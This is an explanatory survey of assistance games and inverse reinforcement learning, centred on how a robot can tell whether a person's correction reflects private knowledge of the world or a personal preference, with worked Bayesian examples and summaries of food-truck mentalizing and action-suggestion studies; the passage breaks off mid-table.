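# Telling a person's private knowledge of the world from private knowledge of their preferences

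## What a person may know that a machine does not

A machine that helps a person usually has to infer what the person wants from what they do. But a person's actions depend on both what they want and what they know, and the machine may be missing either one. For example, a woman might take the arm of a robot carrying coffee down an office corridor and steer it onto another route. She may have seen that the floor ahead is wet, or she may just dislike having the robot pass her desk.

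The robot should take the other route now under either explanation, but what it should do later depends on which one is right. A wet floor matters for everybody's coffee and for every other robot in the building, but only until it dries. Her dislike will still hold tomorrow on a dry floor, and it is no reason to avoid the desk of a colleague who doesn't mind. If the robot mistakes a warning about the puddle for a personal preference, it may detour around her desk for months while a second robot rolls into the water. If it assumes the floor was wet when she simply dislikes the route, it will be back at her desk the next morning and she will have to push it away again.

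When a person corrects a robot's movement, many teaching methods treat the corrected movement as a demonstration of what the person likes. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) objects that behaviour during a correction may not be what the person wants in general.

The distinction is old and ordinary. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe how people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, which concern what is probable, and desires, which concern what is valuable. A single act always reflects both. Even if the woman steered the robot because of the puddle, she did so because she would rather not have coffee on the floor. In that case, the robot could have guessed her preference but did not know about the puddle.

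### The assistance game

Researchers often model such situations as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff, and the payoff depends on preferences that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model an influential early form. Its parts are these:

- The state, s, stands for the facts about the world that bear on how an action turns out: where the robot is, whether the floor is wet.
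- Each player has a set of actions, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state once both have acted.
- The preference parameter, θ, is the unknown quantity that stands for what the person wants, such as how much she minds the robot near her desk.
- The reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), turns a state, the person's action, the robot's action and θ into a number. Both players earn that same number.
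- Observations are whatever each player gets to see. In the 2016 game both players see the state and each other's actions, and the person alone sees θ.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from a distribution that both players know. At each step, the two act, collect the reward and move to a new state. They try to maximize the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The robot pursues the reward but can't observe it, since it could otherwise work back from the reward to θ. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) makes this explicit for a later version of the game, in which the machine observes what happened but not the value the person puts on it.

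Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, and the all-paperclip batch is worth 90θ, so paperclips alone are better than the mix when θ exceeds 5/9. The robot's best choice depends on θ, and its only evidence about θ is the pair of items the person made.

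### Working back from the action to the reason

This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is to find the reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that economists had been doing something very similar for years under the name dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade time against distance, hills, safety and scenery.

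An assistance game extends plain inverse reinforcement learning by having the person and the robot share a reward. Someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee, but a robot that learns this should not start wanting coffee itself. With the shared reward, the robot's goal is for the person to get what she wants.

The inference uses Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ). The probability of θ after seeing action a is proportional to how likely θ made that action, times how probable θ was beforehand. Suppose that every value of θ in the stationery example is equally likely at first, and that the person makes whatever she likes best. She will make two paperclips exactly when θ is above one half, so a robot that sees two paperclips can rule out the lower half of the range. The average of the remaining values is 3/4, which gives 90 paperclips an expected value of 67.5, more than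 that of the mixed batch.

Real people don't always choose the best action, and most models allow for this with noisy-rational choice. The person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where a larger β means fewer errors. If θ is 0.7, two paperclips are worth 1.4 to her, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 0.6. With β at 5, she makes two paperclips about 87% of the time. With β at 1, she does so only 47% of the time, so the robot should draw a much weaker conclusion from her choice.

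When the game runs for many steps, the robot faces a partially observable decision problem, meaning that it must act without seeing everything that matters. It keeps a belief (a probability for each possibility), updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every observation, and chooses actions based on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of behaviours in their game reduces to a problem of this kind with a single decision maker. The number of hidden possibilities is the number of states times the number of values of θ, and the robot can behave optimally if it tracks only the current state and its own belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than games in which several players each hold private observations. The proof depends on θ being the only private information in the game.

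### From a shared view of the world to separate ones

That condition fails in the corridor. If both players see the state, the robot sees any puddle the woman sees, so a push that the visible facts don't explain must reflect θ or be a slip. The robot would have to conclude that she dislikes this route. Under this model, it cannot consider that she sees a wet floor that it does not.

This simplification was deliberate and productive. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person in the game has full information to develop a faster solution method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Theorists still use the simplification. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person and the robot both know the world state, and only the goal parameter is private.

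A paper's wording can hide what its model assumes. In the abstract of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues write that the human observes "a latent state of the world", but in the game they define, that hidden state is her preference. The label hardly matters for their theorems, but it matters a good deal when a robot has to decide whether to warn other robots about the corridor.

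In 2020 Shah and colleagues published a definition of the assistance game that let each side see only part of the world, but they did not study its consequences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, adapted an earlier game in which a person may switch a machine off. They changed the meaning of S from the person's preferences to a state of the world that both sides may know only in part. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, treated the general case, in which each player receives its own observations step by step and can affect what the other observes. Tong added private knowledge on the machine's side, arguing that the 2016 model covers what the human wants but leaves out what the machine knows that the human does not.

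With separate observations the robot has to reason about a pair of unknowns, and there is a step in between, because the woman acts on what she has seen and not on the state directly. For a single action the rule becomes

P(s, θ | a) ∝ P(s, θ) × Σ P(a | o, θ) × P(o | s),

where the sum runs over everything she might have observed, o. In words: for each combination of floor and preference, ask what she would probably have seen, what someone with those preferences would do having seen it, and how plausible the combination was to start with. The price is computational. Emmons and colleagues note that finding the best pair of behaviours in these games is, in general, as hard as the hardest multi-player problems with private observations, and the neat reduction of 2016 no longer applies.

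More data of the same kind may not settle the matter either. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a perfect record of how often someone picks each action in each state fixes 20 numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's formula there are 321 unknowns, made up of the rewards, the beliefs about what leads to what and the weight on the future. Many combinations of belief and desire will therefore fit the record equally well. Researchers get around this by making an assumption about either the preferences or the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, so the direction of their serves reveals what they believe about their chances. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and then estimate their preferences, which rules out false beliefs by assumption.

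### Knowledge, error and false belief

False beliefs are common, though, and so are slips. The woman in the corridor may remember a puddle that a cleaner mopped up an hour ago, or she may have meant only to nudge the robot aside and pushed too hard. The robot senses the same push on its arm in both cases.

Noisy-rational choice treats every such surprise as an error. Rawat and Rust point out that the same formula also describes a person who never errs. In the economists' version, the chooser always takes the best action, and her choices look random only because she weighs things the researcher cannot see. The formula is the same if those unseen things follow a particular bell-like distribution. A low β can therefore mean that a person is careless or that she is well informed.

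*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose that doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but the hospital's data set leaves out blood pressure. A standard algorithm would infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time, when in fact every decision was right. The data fit both explanations equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more.

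A false belief differs from a slip because it is systematic, so the person will act on it again. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers preferences and beliefs together, and tries it on simple maps of a neighbourhood with a few places to eat. In one case, somebody takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, passing near a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was shut. The model keeps both possibilities open. The more firmly the walker believed the noodle shop was open, the more the detour suggests a taste for noodles. If the walker knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way about whether they like noodles.

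People can also act sensibly on false beliefs caused by faulty memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone looking for a lost phone in places that seem absurd to anyone who knows where it is. They simulated users with fading memories in a small maze, and their method worked out how forgetful each user was from fewer than 100 observed steps. An assistant that knows how forgetful someone is can choose between a reminder and direct advice. The simulation was an easy test because the method already had the right general model of how memory fades and needed only to find the rate. Other people hold no particular false belief but have not yet learned to act well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, treat this case separately because the usual methods assume near-expert behaviour from the start.

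The woman's push gives the robot in the corridor evidence of what she believes, but her belief is evidence about the floor only to the extent that she is in a position to know about it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies this caution in a system that takes spoken or written corrections. The system updates its record of the world directly from its own observations, but it treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until observations confirm it, contradict it or prompt an active check. A statement of preference needs different handling, because inspecting the floor can't show that the woman is wrong when she says she doesn't like the robot near her desk.

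### Deferring, obeying and inferring

A robot's response to a person may involve inference, deference or obedience, which are easy to confuse. Inference is working out why the person acted. Deference is leaving the decision to her, either because of what she may know or as a fixed rule. Obedience is doing what she ordered, regardless of what the robot concludes about her reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, and practical authority, which bears on what to do. A doctor giving a diagnosis has theoretical authority, and so does the woman who has seen the puddle. She would have less of it if the robot had its own clear view of a dry floor, but she would have just as much say over what happens around her own desk.

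*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that carries out her literal orders. The result assumes that the robot has a sound model of her. The paper also examines what happens when the robot is wrong about which features of a situation she cares about, or about how rational she is, and it favours a robot that sometimes departs from orders but errs on the side of obeying. A robot with no notion of wet floors is missing a feature she cares about, so it could study her pushes carefully, decide that this one was a mistake, and carry the coffee on into the puddle.

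## Weighing two explanations of one unexpected action

Suppose the robot can carry the coffee along route A, which passes the woman's desk, or along route B, which is longer. On an ordinary day, A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 8. A wet floor would lower A's value by 10, and if she dislikes the robot passing her desk, that would lower it by 6. The robot assigns each possibility a probability of 0.1 and treats the two as independent. Only the woman can see the floor ahead.

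Before she acts, the robot expects A to be worth 10 − (0.1 × 10) − (0.1 × 6) = 8.4. That is slightly better than 8, so it sets off along A. Then she takes its arm and steers it onto B.

To interpret the push, the robot has to calculate how likely she was to give it in each case. Under noisy-rational choice with β = 1, the chance that she picks B is 1 / (1 + exp(value of A − value of B)). For the last column of the table, the robot multiplies each prior by the chance of B in that case and divides by the sum of the four products, 0.285.

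| Situation | Prior | Value of A | Chance she picks B | Probability after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, no dislike | 0.81 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.339 |
| Wet floor, no dislike | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9997 | 0.316 |
| Dry floor, dislike | 0.09 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.310 |
| Wet floor and dislike | 0.01 | −6 | almost 1 | 0.035 |

The two rows with a wet floor add up to 0.35, and so do the two rows with a dislike. The chance of neither is 0.34. The three figures sum to more than 1 because both reasons may hold at once. Each reason is now about three and a half times as likely as it was, but the robot still has no grounds for favoring either.

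If neither reason holds, she made a mistake or has a motive that the robot's model leaves out. This case has a probability of one third because a person with β at 1 picks the worse of these two routes 12% of the time. With β at 2, its probability would fall to 0.07 and the other two would rise to 0.49 each. The robot can be more confident that a careful person had one of the two reasons, but it still can't tell which.

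The robot can still decide what to do. Route A is now worth 10 − 3.5 − 2.1, or about 4.4, so the robot should stay on B. Either a wet floor or a dislike would be enough to make B the better route.

### The next morning

Each new day, the floor is wet with probability 0.1, regardless of the day before, but a dislike carries over. A robot that attributed the push only to a wet floor still gives the dislike a probability of 0.1, so it values A at 8.4 and drives past her desk again. A robot that kept both explanations gives the dislike a probability of 0.35, so it values A at 10 − 1 − 2.1, or about 6.9, and takes B.

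The cautious robot is probably wrong about her, since the odds are still almost two to one that she doesn't mind. It takes B because wrongly taking A would be worse than wrongly taking B. If she doesn't mind, A is worth 9 on average once the robot allows for puddles, and taking B loses her 1. If she does mind, A is worth only 3, and driving past her desk loses her 5. With these numbers, the robot should avoid A whenever the chance that she minds is above one in six.

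A robot with no concept of wet floors would also take B, so the next morning it would behave just like the robot that kept both explanations. But after the first push it would assign the dislike a probability of 0.48, which is too high, because a slip is the only other explanation it can consider. It would also have nothing to pass on about a puddle.

Now suppose she picks the route herself that morning. If she picks B, the chance of a dislike rises from 0.35 to 0.71 when the robot can't see the floor, and to 0.81 when it can see that the floor is dry. When the floor is visibly wet, the chance stays at 0.35, because almost anyone would avoid the puddle. If she picks A, the chance drops to 0.01 and the robot can go back to the short route.

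Choosing A is so informative because someone with the dislike would do it less than 2% of the time. Choosing B is weaker evidence, since she might also do it because of a new puddle or by mistake.

### Why one choice cannot separate them

The formula for her choice contains only the difference in value between the routes. If a wet floor took 6 from A instead of 10, the two middle rows of the table would be identical in every column, and the push would give no way to tell a wet floor from a dislike. The actual gap between 10 and 6 barely helps, because she picks B 99.97% of the time with the wet floor alone and 98.2% of the time with the dislike alone, a ratio of 1.02.

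So which reason the robot considers likelier depends almost entirely on what it believed before the push. If it had started with probabilities of 0.15 for a wet floor and 0.05 for a dislike, the push would have raised them to 0.52 and 0.17, which is still a ratio of about three to one.

Some facts don't affect her choice. The chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* shows that adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If a spill made both routes worse by 3, she would steer the robot as often as before.

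Game theorists built this equivalence into their models early on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered players who may not know what physical outcome their actions will produce, or how much somebody values that outcome. Harsanyi treated both as cases of not knowing the payoff function, which maps actions to the values of their outcomes. Each player has a "type" made up of everything the player privately knows, which can include facts about the player's tastes and surroundings. A theorist can predict how people will play one game without separating these two kinds of facts, which is why Garber and colleagues could give the symbol S a new meaning in their off-switch game.

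The theorems of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also hold whether θ is a state of the world or a preference. Their assistance game lasts many rounds, and nature fixes a value of θ for each round in advance. In each round, the assistant responds to the human's action and then observes the reward, but not the rewards other responses would have produced.

The paper measures success in this game against the policy pair that would have been optimal in hindsight, made up of a fixed rule from θ to human actions and a fixed rule from human actions to responses. Finding that pair is hard because there are so many candidates. With 20 values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5²⁵, or about 300 quadrillion. The paper's algorithms run in a reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the optimal pair would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm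 can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most researchers believe they are not.

The assistant only needs to learn to choose B after a push towards B, whether the reason for the push is a puddle or a dislike, so it never has to find out what θ is about. It always moves after the human, so it never faces the robot's problem of choosing a route the next morning before anyone has touched it. θ may take a new value every round, so the guarantee doesn't require anything to persist between rounds. A robot that has to act alone or for somebody else needs to learn more than how to respond to a push.

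### Four marks that separate facts from preferences

Four features of a reason help show whether it is a fact about the world or a preference: how long it lasts, which other situations it affects, whether someone else can check it, and whether it would matter to a different person. None of these defines the difference, and each has exceptions.

The result depended mostly on how long each cause would last. Her second choice of B was informative because the first puddle had probably gone by then, while a dislike would have remained. If the water had come from an unfixed leak, the floor would have been wet both mornings. A second push would then leave the probability of a wet floor at 0.50 and of a dislike at 0.49, so the robot would be surer that she had a reason but no closer to knowing which. Repetition therefore helps to distinguish the causes only if one of them could have changed in between.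 Some facts, such as a broken tile, last for months, and some preferences, such as wanting quiet during a headache, last for an afternoon. The robot therefore needs some idea of how long each kind of reason usually lasts.

Scope is the range of other situations in which the same reason would affect the woman's behavior. If she dislikes having the robot near her, she should also object when it brings paper instead of coffee, or when it comes from the other direction. If she moves to a desk on route B, she should then object to the robot using route B, whereas a puddle on route A would still be a reason to avoid route A. This evidence depends on the robot describing the reason correctly. If it had recorded "dislikes route A" rather than "dislikes having the robot nearby", it would wrongly expect her to keep avoiding route A after the move.

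The robot or another person can often check a fact directly. Suppose the robot goes back on the first morning and looks at the floor. If it finds a puddle, the chance of a dislike falls from 0.35 to its original 0.10, because the puddle fully accounts for the push. If the floor is dry, the chance rises to 0.48. Either way, the robot learns about her preference by testing the rival explanation, without observing anything more about her. It has to look soon, because a floor that is dry at noon may have been wet at nine. It also needs a sensor that can detect the problem, since a camera can't pick up a smell of gas.

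The remaining difference is whether the reason would matter to a different person, which economists have studied closely in auction theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), a background paper for that year's economics prize, distinguishes private values from common values. A private value depends on the bidder, like the pleasure of looking at a painting, whereas a common value affects what the item is worth to every bidder, like the amount of oil under an unexplored tract when companies bid for drilling rights.

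The practical test is whether a bidder would change her valuation on learning what another bidder knows. Oil companies, for example, may each pay for their own geological tests, and each would probably revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results. In the purely private case that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, one bidder's valuation contains no information about anyone else's. If the bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid, each should bid what the object is worth to her, without guessing what the others know.

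A colleague's behaviour can therefore help the robot interpret the woman's. Suppose a colleague who can also see the floor steers the robot off route A on the same morning, and his dislikes are independent of hers and just as common. The chance of a wet floor then rises from 0.35 to 0.72, and the chance that she has a dislike falls to 0.20. If he sends the robot along A instead, the floor is almost certainly dry and the chance that she has a dislike rises to 0.48, the same as if the robot had inspected the floor and found it dry.

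Most goods have both private and common value. A buyer may love a painting and also care what it will fetch later, which depends on other people's tastes. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) presents a model in which the winner's payoff may depend on the winner's own preferences, the preferences of others and the qualities of the object. In the office, a colleague who wants to stay on good terms with the woman likewise has a reason to keep his coffee away from her desk, even if he has no objection to the route. For a robot that works for him, her dislike is a fact about the world.

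Psychologists have proposed that people use similar marks when they explain one another's behaviour. In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested one such theory, by Harold Kelley. Subjects read descriptions of 16 responses by other people, covering emotions, accomplishments, opinions and actions, and judged whether the cause lay in the person or elsewhere. Some were also told whether other people respond in the same way (consensus), whether the person responds that way only to this particular thing (distinctiveness), and whether the person does so on other occasions (consistency). Consensus corresponds to whether the reason matters to a different person, distinctiveness to scope, and consistency to persistence.

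### How people infer beliefs and desires together

People make joint inferences of this kind from very little behaviour. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied these inferences with short animations about food trucks. A typical animation is set on a campus with two parking spots and three trucks that may come, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. A hungry student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

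Most viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. Because that truck never appears in the animation, viewers can't work out that it was his favourite without attributing a false belief to him, or identify that belief without supposing that he wanted something he didn't find.

The model that Baker and colleagues built treats the student as a planner who sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and then heads for the best truck he expects to reach, at a small cost per step. He chooses by the noisy-rational rule. An observer runs the planner backwards. For a single action the calculation adds a step to the rule for the corridor:

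P(b₀, b, θ, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b, θ) × P(b | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, θ, s),

where s is the true position of the trucks, o is what the student sees, b₀ and b are his beliefs before and after seeing it, θ is his liking for each truck and a is what he does. The added step is P(b | o, b₀), which gives what he would come to believe after looking.

In the first experiment, 16 people from a subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched animations that varied the trucks, the walls, the starting point and the path. They rated how much the walker liked each truck, and what he had thought was in the far spot when he set out. The analysis covered 73 of 78 scenarios, leaving out five in which the walker's path made no sense for a rational agent.

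In the second experiment, 176 participants recruited online knew a walker's order of preference among three food carts. Only the walker could see which cart stood in each of three places, and two of the carts might be closed. Participants judged from his path how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was. In one case he looked at the north spot, then at the west spot, and returned to the north. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that his favourite was in the west and his second choice was in the north, which implies that the favourite was closed.

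Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. In TrueBelief, the walker already knows where everything is. In NoCost, walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic predicts ratings directly from movement towards or away from a spot, using weights fitted to the data and no model of the walker's mind. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements on scenarios not used for fitting.

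| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart positions, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief makes the same assumption as a robot that thinks the woman sees only what it sees. It fails completely on beliefs, as expected, but it also does worse on desires. If the student must have known that the Mexican truck was absent, an observer can't learn from his walk around the building whether he likes Mexican food, and the model needs another explanation for the walk. NoCost fails because a detour is evidence of desire only if the student would otherwise avoid the extra walking.

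The motion rule predicts belief ratings about as well as the full model does, so those ratings alone wouldn't show that people reason about minds. The case for the full model is that it predicts desires and cart positions better and uses one set of principles in both experiments, whereas the motion rule needed 10 fitted weights for the first and 48 for the second.

Neither experiment posed exactly the robot's problem. Observers in the first could see the trucks and had to infer the student's beliefs and desires, while those in the second knew his desires and had to infer where the carts were. The robot in the corridor knows neither what the floor is like nor what the person prefers. It also has only one push to go on, whereas the observers saw a whole path. When the student went straight to the near truck, both the model and the participants drew much weaker conclusions than when he first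 went to look behind the building. A high correlation between the model's and participants' conclusions shows only that the model predicts what people conclude, and people may be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are more rational than they really are.

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *POPKI*, later extended the food-truck approach to three-dimensional scenes and tested what people conclude when someone had no real choice. Their 84 participants watched a small animated block with eyes approach one of two objects repeatedly, then rated how surprised they were when it approached the other. They were very surprised if the block had been able to see both objects from the start. They were much less surprised if a barrier had hidden one of them, because the block's earlier trips then revealed little about what it preferred. The number of trips did not change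 this, because the barrier was there every time.

The model in that study tracks what the block has seen, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.85. The correlations were −0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.19 for GPT-4o, two general-purpose AI models that newer ones have since overtaken. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the lack of any explicit record of what the block could see.

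Roboticists have also applied joint inference to people's beliefs about the robot itself. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 102 people steer a figure past a virtual robot to a goal. In each round, the robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them, and the participants knew which to expect. People with the same goal took different paths because they expected different things of the robot. Some information about those expectations could be inferred from their movements, though the inference was noisy.

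Ignoring such beliefs can lead to wrong conclusions about what a person wants. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids hardwood floors because it gets stuck on them. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, although the robot did the best it could. Gong and Zhang's method infers both what the owner wants and what the owner believes the robot can do. In their tests, methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct sometimes inferred the exact opposite of the real preferences.

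The woman in the corridor might likewise steer the robot onto B because she thinks it will tip over at a door sill on A. She would do this every morning, whatever the state of the floor, so a robot that looked only at whether her behavior persisted would record that she dislikes A. But the robot can check her belief, and it could change her mind by crossing the sill once without spilling the coffee.

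## Reading the action as information about the world

A machine's task is easier when it can assume it knows the person's goals. If both want the same thing and the person sees more, an unexpected action means that the person either knows something the machine doesn't or has made a mistake. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) presents a method for this case and introduces it with an example from aviation. A pilot flying low knows that another aircraft is off to the left when an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The recommendation isn't an order, and the pilot has a good reason to ignore it. But the pilot can also ask when a turn towards traffic would be the right thing to recommend. One answer is that there is high ground ahead, so the pilot should now consider high ground more likely, although the controller never mentioned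 it.

### A suggestion as a sensor reading

The method treats a suggested action as one more observation of the state. After each of its own actions, the machine updates its belief as follows:

b′(s′) ∝ P(g | s′) × P(z | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here a is the action the machine has just taken, z is what its sensors then report, and g is the action the person suggests. The sum updates the old belief b(s) for changes in the world since the last step. The machine then weights each possible new state s′ by how likely the sensor reading is in that state and how likely the person would be to suggest g in it. Without the factor P(g | s′), this would be the standard update for any machine that can't see the whole state.

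The new factor seems to require a model of the person, which the machine doesn't have. Asmar and Kochenderfer instead use the machine's own policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. If the person shares the machine's goals, a well-informed person should suggest the action the machine would take if it could see the state perfectly. They turn this into probabilities in two ways.

In the scaled rational model, the person suggests the machine's preferred action for the true state with probability τ, and the other actions share the remaining 1 − τ equally. In the noisy-rational model, the probability P(g | s) that the person suggests action g in state s is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, g)), where Q(s, g) is the value of taking action g in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A disastrous slip is as likely as a harmless one in the scaled model, but much rarer in the noisy-rational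 model.

In the corridor, the robot's conclusion about the floor depends on the choice of model. Suppose the robot assumes that the woman doesn't mind it passing her desk, so only a wet floor could make route B better than route A. Before her push, it gives a wet floor a probability of 0.1. After the push, that probability rises to 0.48 under the noisy model with β at 1, 0.92 under the scaled model with τ at 0.99, and 0.25 under the scaled model with τ at 0.75. The robot should take B whenever the probability exceeds 0.2, so it accepts her suggestion in all three cases, but it would have good grounds to warn other robots only at 0.92.

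Using the machine's policy in this way skips a step in the general rule for the corridor, which summed over everything the woman might have observed. Asmar and Kochenderfer instead assume that the suggestion depends only on the state, as though the person saw everything relevant.

A machine can also learn from data how people respond to things it can't see. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) does this for self-driving cars. Its model maps another driver's observed path to several possible layouts of the road ahead of that driver, because the same movement may fit both heavy traffic and an open road. The car then adds these layouts to its own map. The driver doesn't have to share the car's goals. However, the approach requires recordings of drivers in similar situations, while Asmar and Kochenderfer's method needs no data about the person.

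### Fewer suggestions for the same result

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their method on two standard simulated problems. In Tag, a machine chases an opponent around a grid and can detect it only when they are in the same square. Each move loses 1 point, a successful tag earns 10, and a failed attempt loses 10. In RockSample, a rover is given the location of every rock but not which rocks are worth sampling. Sampling a good rock or leaving the area earns 10 points, and sampling a bad rock loses 10. The rover can check rocks with a sensor that is less accurate at greater distances. One version has eight rocks and no penalty for using the sensor, and the other has four rocks and deducts 1 point per reading.

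In the main tests, the suggester knew the true state and recommended the action the machine's own policy would choose in that state. The table gives average rewards and, in brackets, the number of suggestions that differed from what the machine was about to do.

| Machine | Tag | RockSample, eight rocks | RockSample, four rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no suggestions | −10.7 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Follows every suggestion | −1.6 (3.7) | 28.5 (15.3) | 16.9 (8.4) |
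| Follows half of them | −6.8 (15.2) | 23.8 (15.1) | 12.7 (7.8) |
| Updates, scaled, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 (3.1) | 27.4 (6.4) | 16.4 (2.8) |
| Updates, scaled, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 (3.9) | 27.0 (7.8) | 16.3 (3.2) |
| Updates, noisy, β = 5 | −1.8 (3.2) | 27.5 (7.8) | 16.4 (4.6) |
| Updates, noisy, β = 1 | −2.4 (3.6) | 26.8 (10.6) | 16.2 (5.2) |
| Sees the true state | −1.7 | 28.4 | 16.7 |

With a suggester this good, a rover that simply follows suggestions does as well as one that sees the true state. Rovers that update their beliefs score almost as high, but with four rocks the scaled version needs only a third as many suggestions. A rover that follows without updating may take one step north towards a good rock and then turn back unless told to go north again, because it still has no reason to think the rock is good. The suggester therefore has to repeat the suggestion at each step. A rover that updates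 infers from the first suggestion that something in the north is worth having, and keeps going.

The saving is much smaller in Tag, probably because the opponent keeps moving. Information about its location soon goes out of date, unlike information about which rocks are good.

Updating also lets a cautious machine lose less of the benefit of advice. In Tag, a machine that follows only half of its adviser's suggestions gets a little under half of the benefit, and its chase lasts through 15 suggestions. The scaled machine with τ at 0.5 is just as cautious, but every suggestion shifts its belief a little, and it scores −3.6 after about four suggestions.

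Asmar and Kochenderfer then replaced some of the suggestions with random ones. The machine that followed every suggestion did badly as the share of random ones grew. The updating machines still did better than an unaided one when more than half of the suggestions were random, because they weighed each suggestion against what they already believed.

In another test with four rocks, the suggester no longer knew the true state. One suggester began by giving each good rock a 75% chance of being good and each bad rock a 25% chance. The machine that followed it scored 13.7, and the scaled machine with τ at 0.99 scored 14.6. Both machines needed about three suggestions, so updating didn't save any this time. Another suggester was certain about the good rocks but undecided about the bad ones, and the machine that followed it scored higher than the scaled machine, 16.0 to 15.2. A suggester that began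 with even odds on every rock never disagreed with the machine, so it didn't help.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because none of the partly informed suggesters initially favoured the wrong answer about any rock. The updating machine treats a hesitant suggester as all-knowing, which does no harm if the suggester's hunches are always right. The tests therefore don't cover someone like the woman who remembers a puddle that a cleaner has since mopped up. They also had no human participants, and the main suggester behaved almost exactly as the updating machines assumed.

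### Learning how far to trust the adviser

The 2022 method needs a value for τ or β before it starts. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) have the machine infer the suggester's reliability as well as the state. They use the noisy model with five candidate values of β (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10). A suggester with β = 0 recommends actions at random. The machine keeps a joint belief over states and values of β. Suggestions that fit what the machine has learned from its own sensors make a high β more likely, and the machine then gives later suggestions more weight.

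The table shows average rewards from the new tests. The fourth column is for a machine that always assumes β is 5 when it updates its beliefs, and the last is for a machine that learns β.

| Problem and suggester's true β | Ignores suggestions | Follows all | Assumes β = 5 | Learns β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 1 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −9.7 | −8.0 |
| Tag, 2 | −10.7 | −7.7 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Tag, 5 | −10.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
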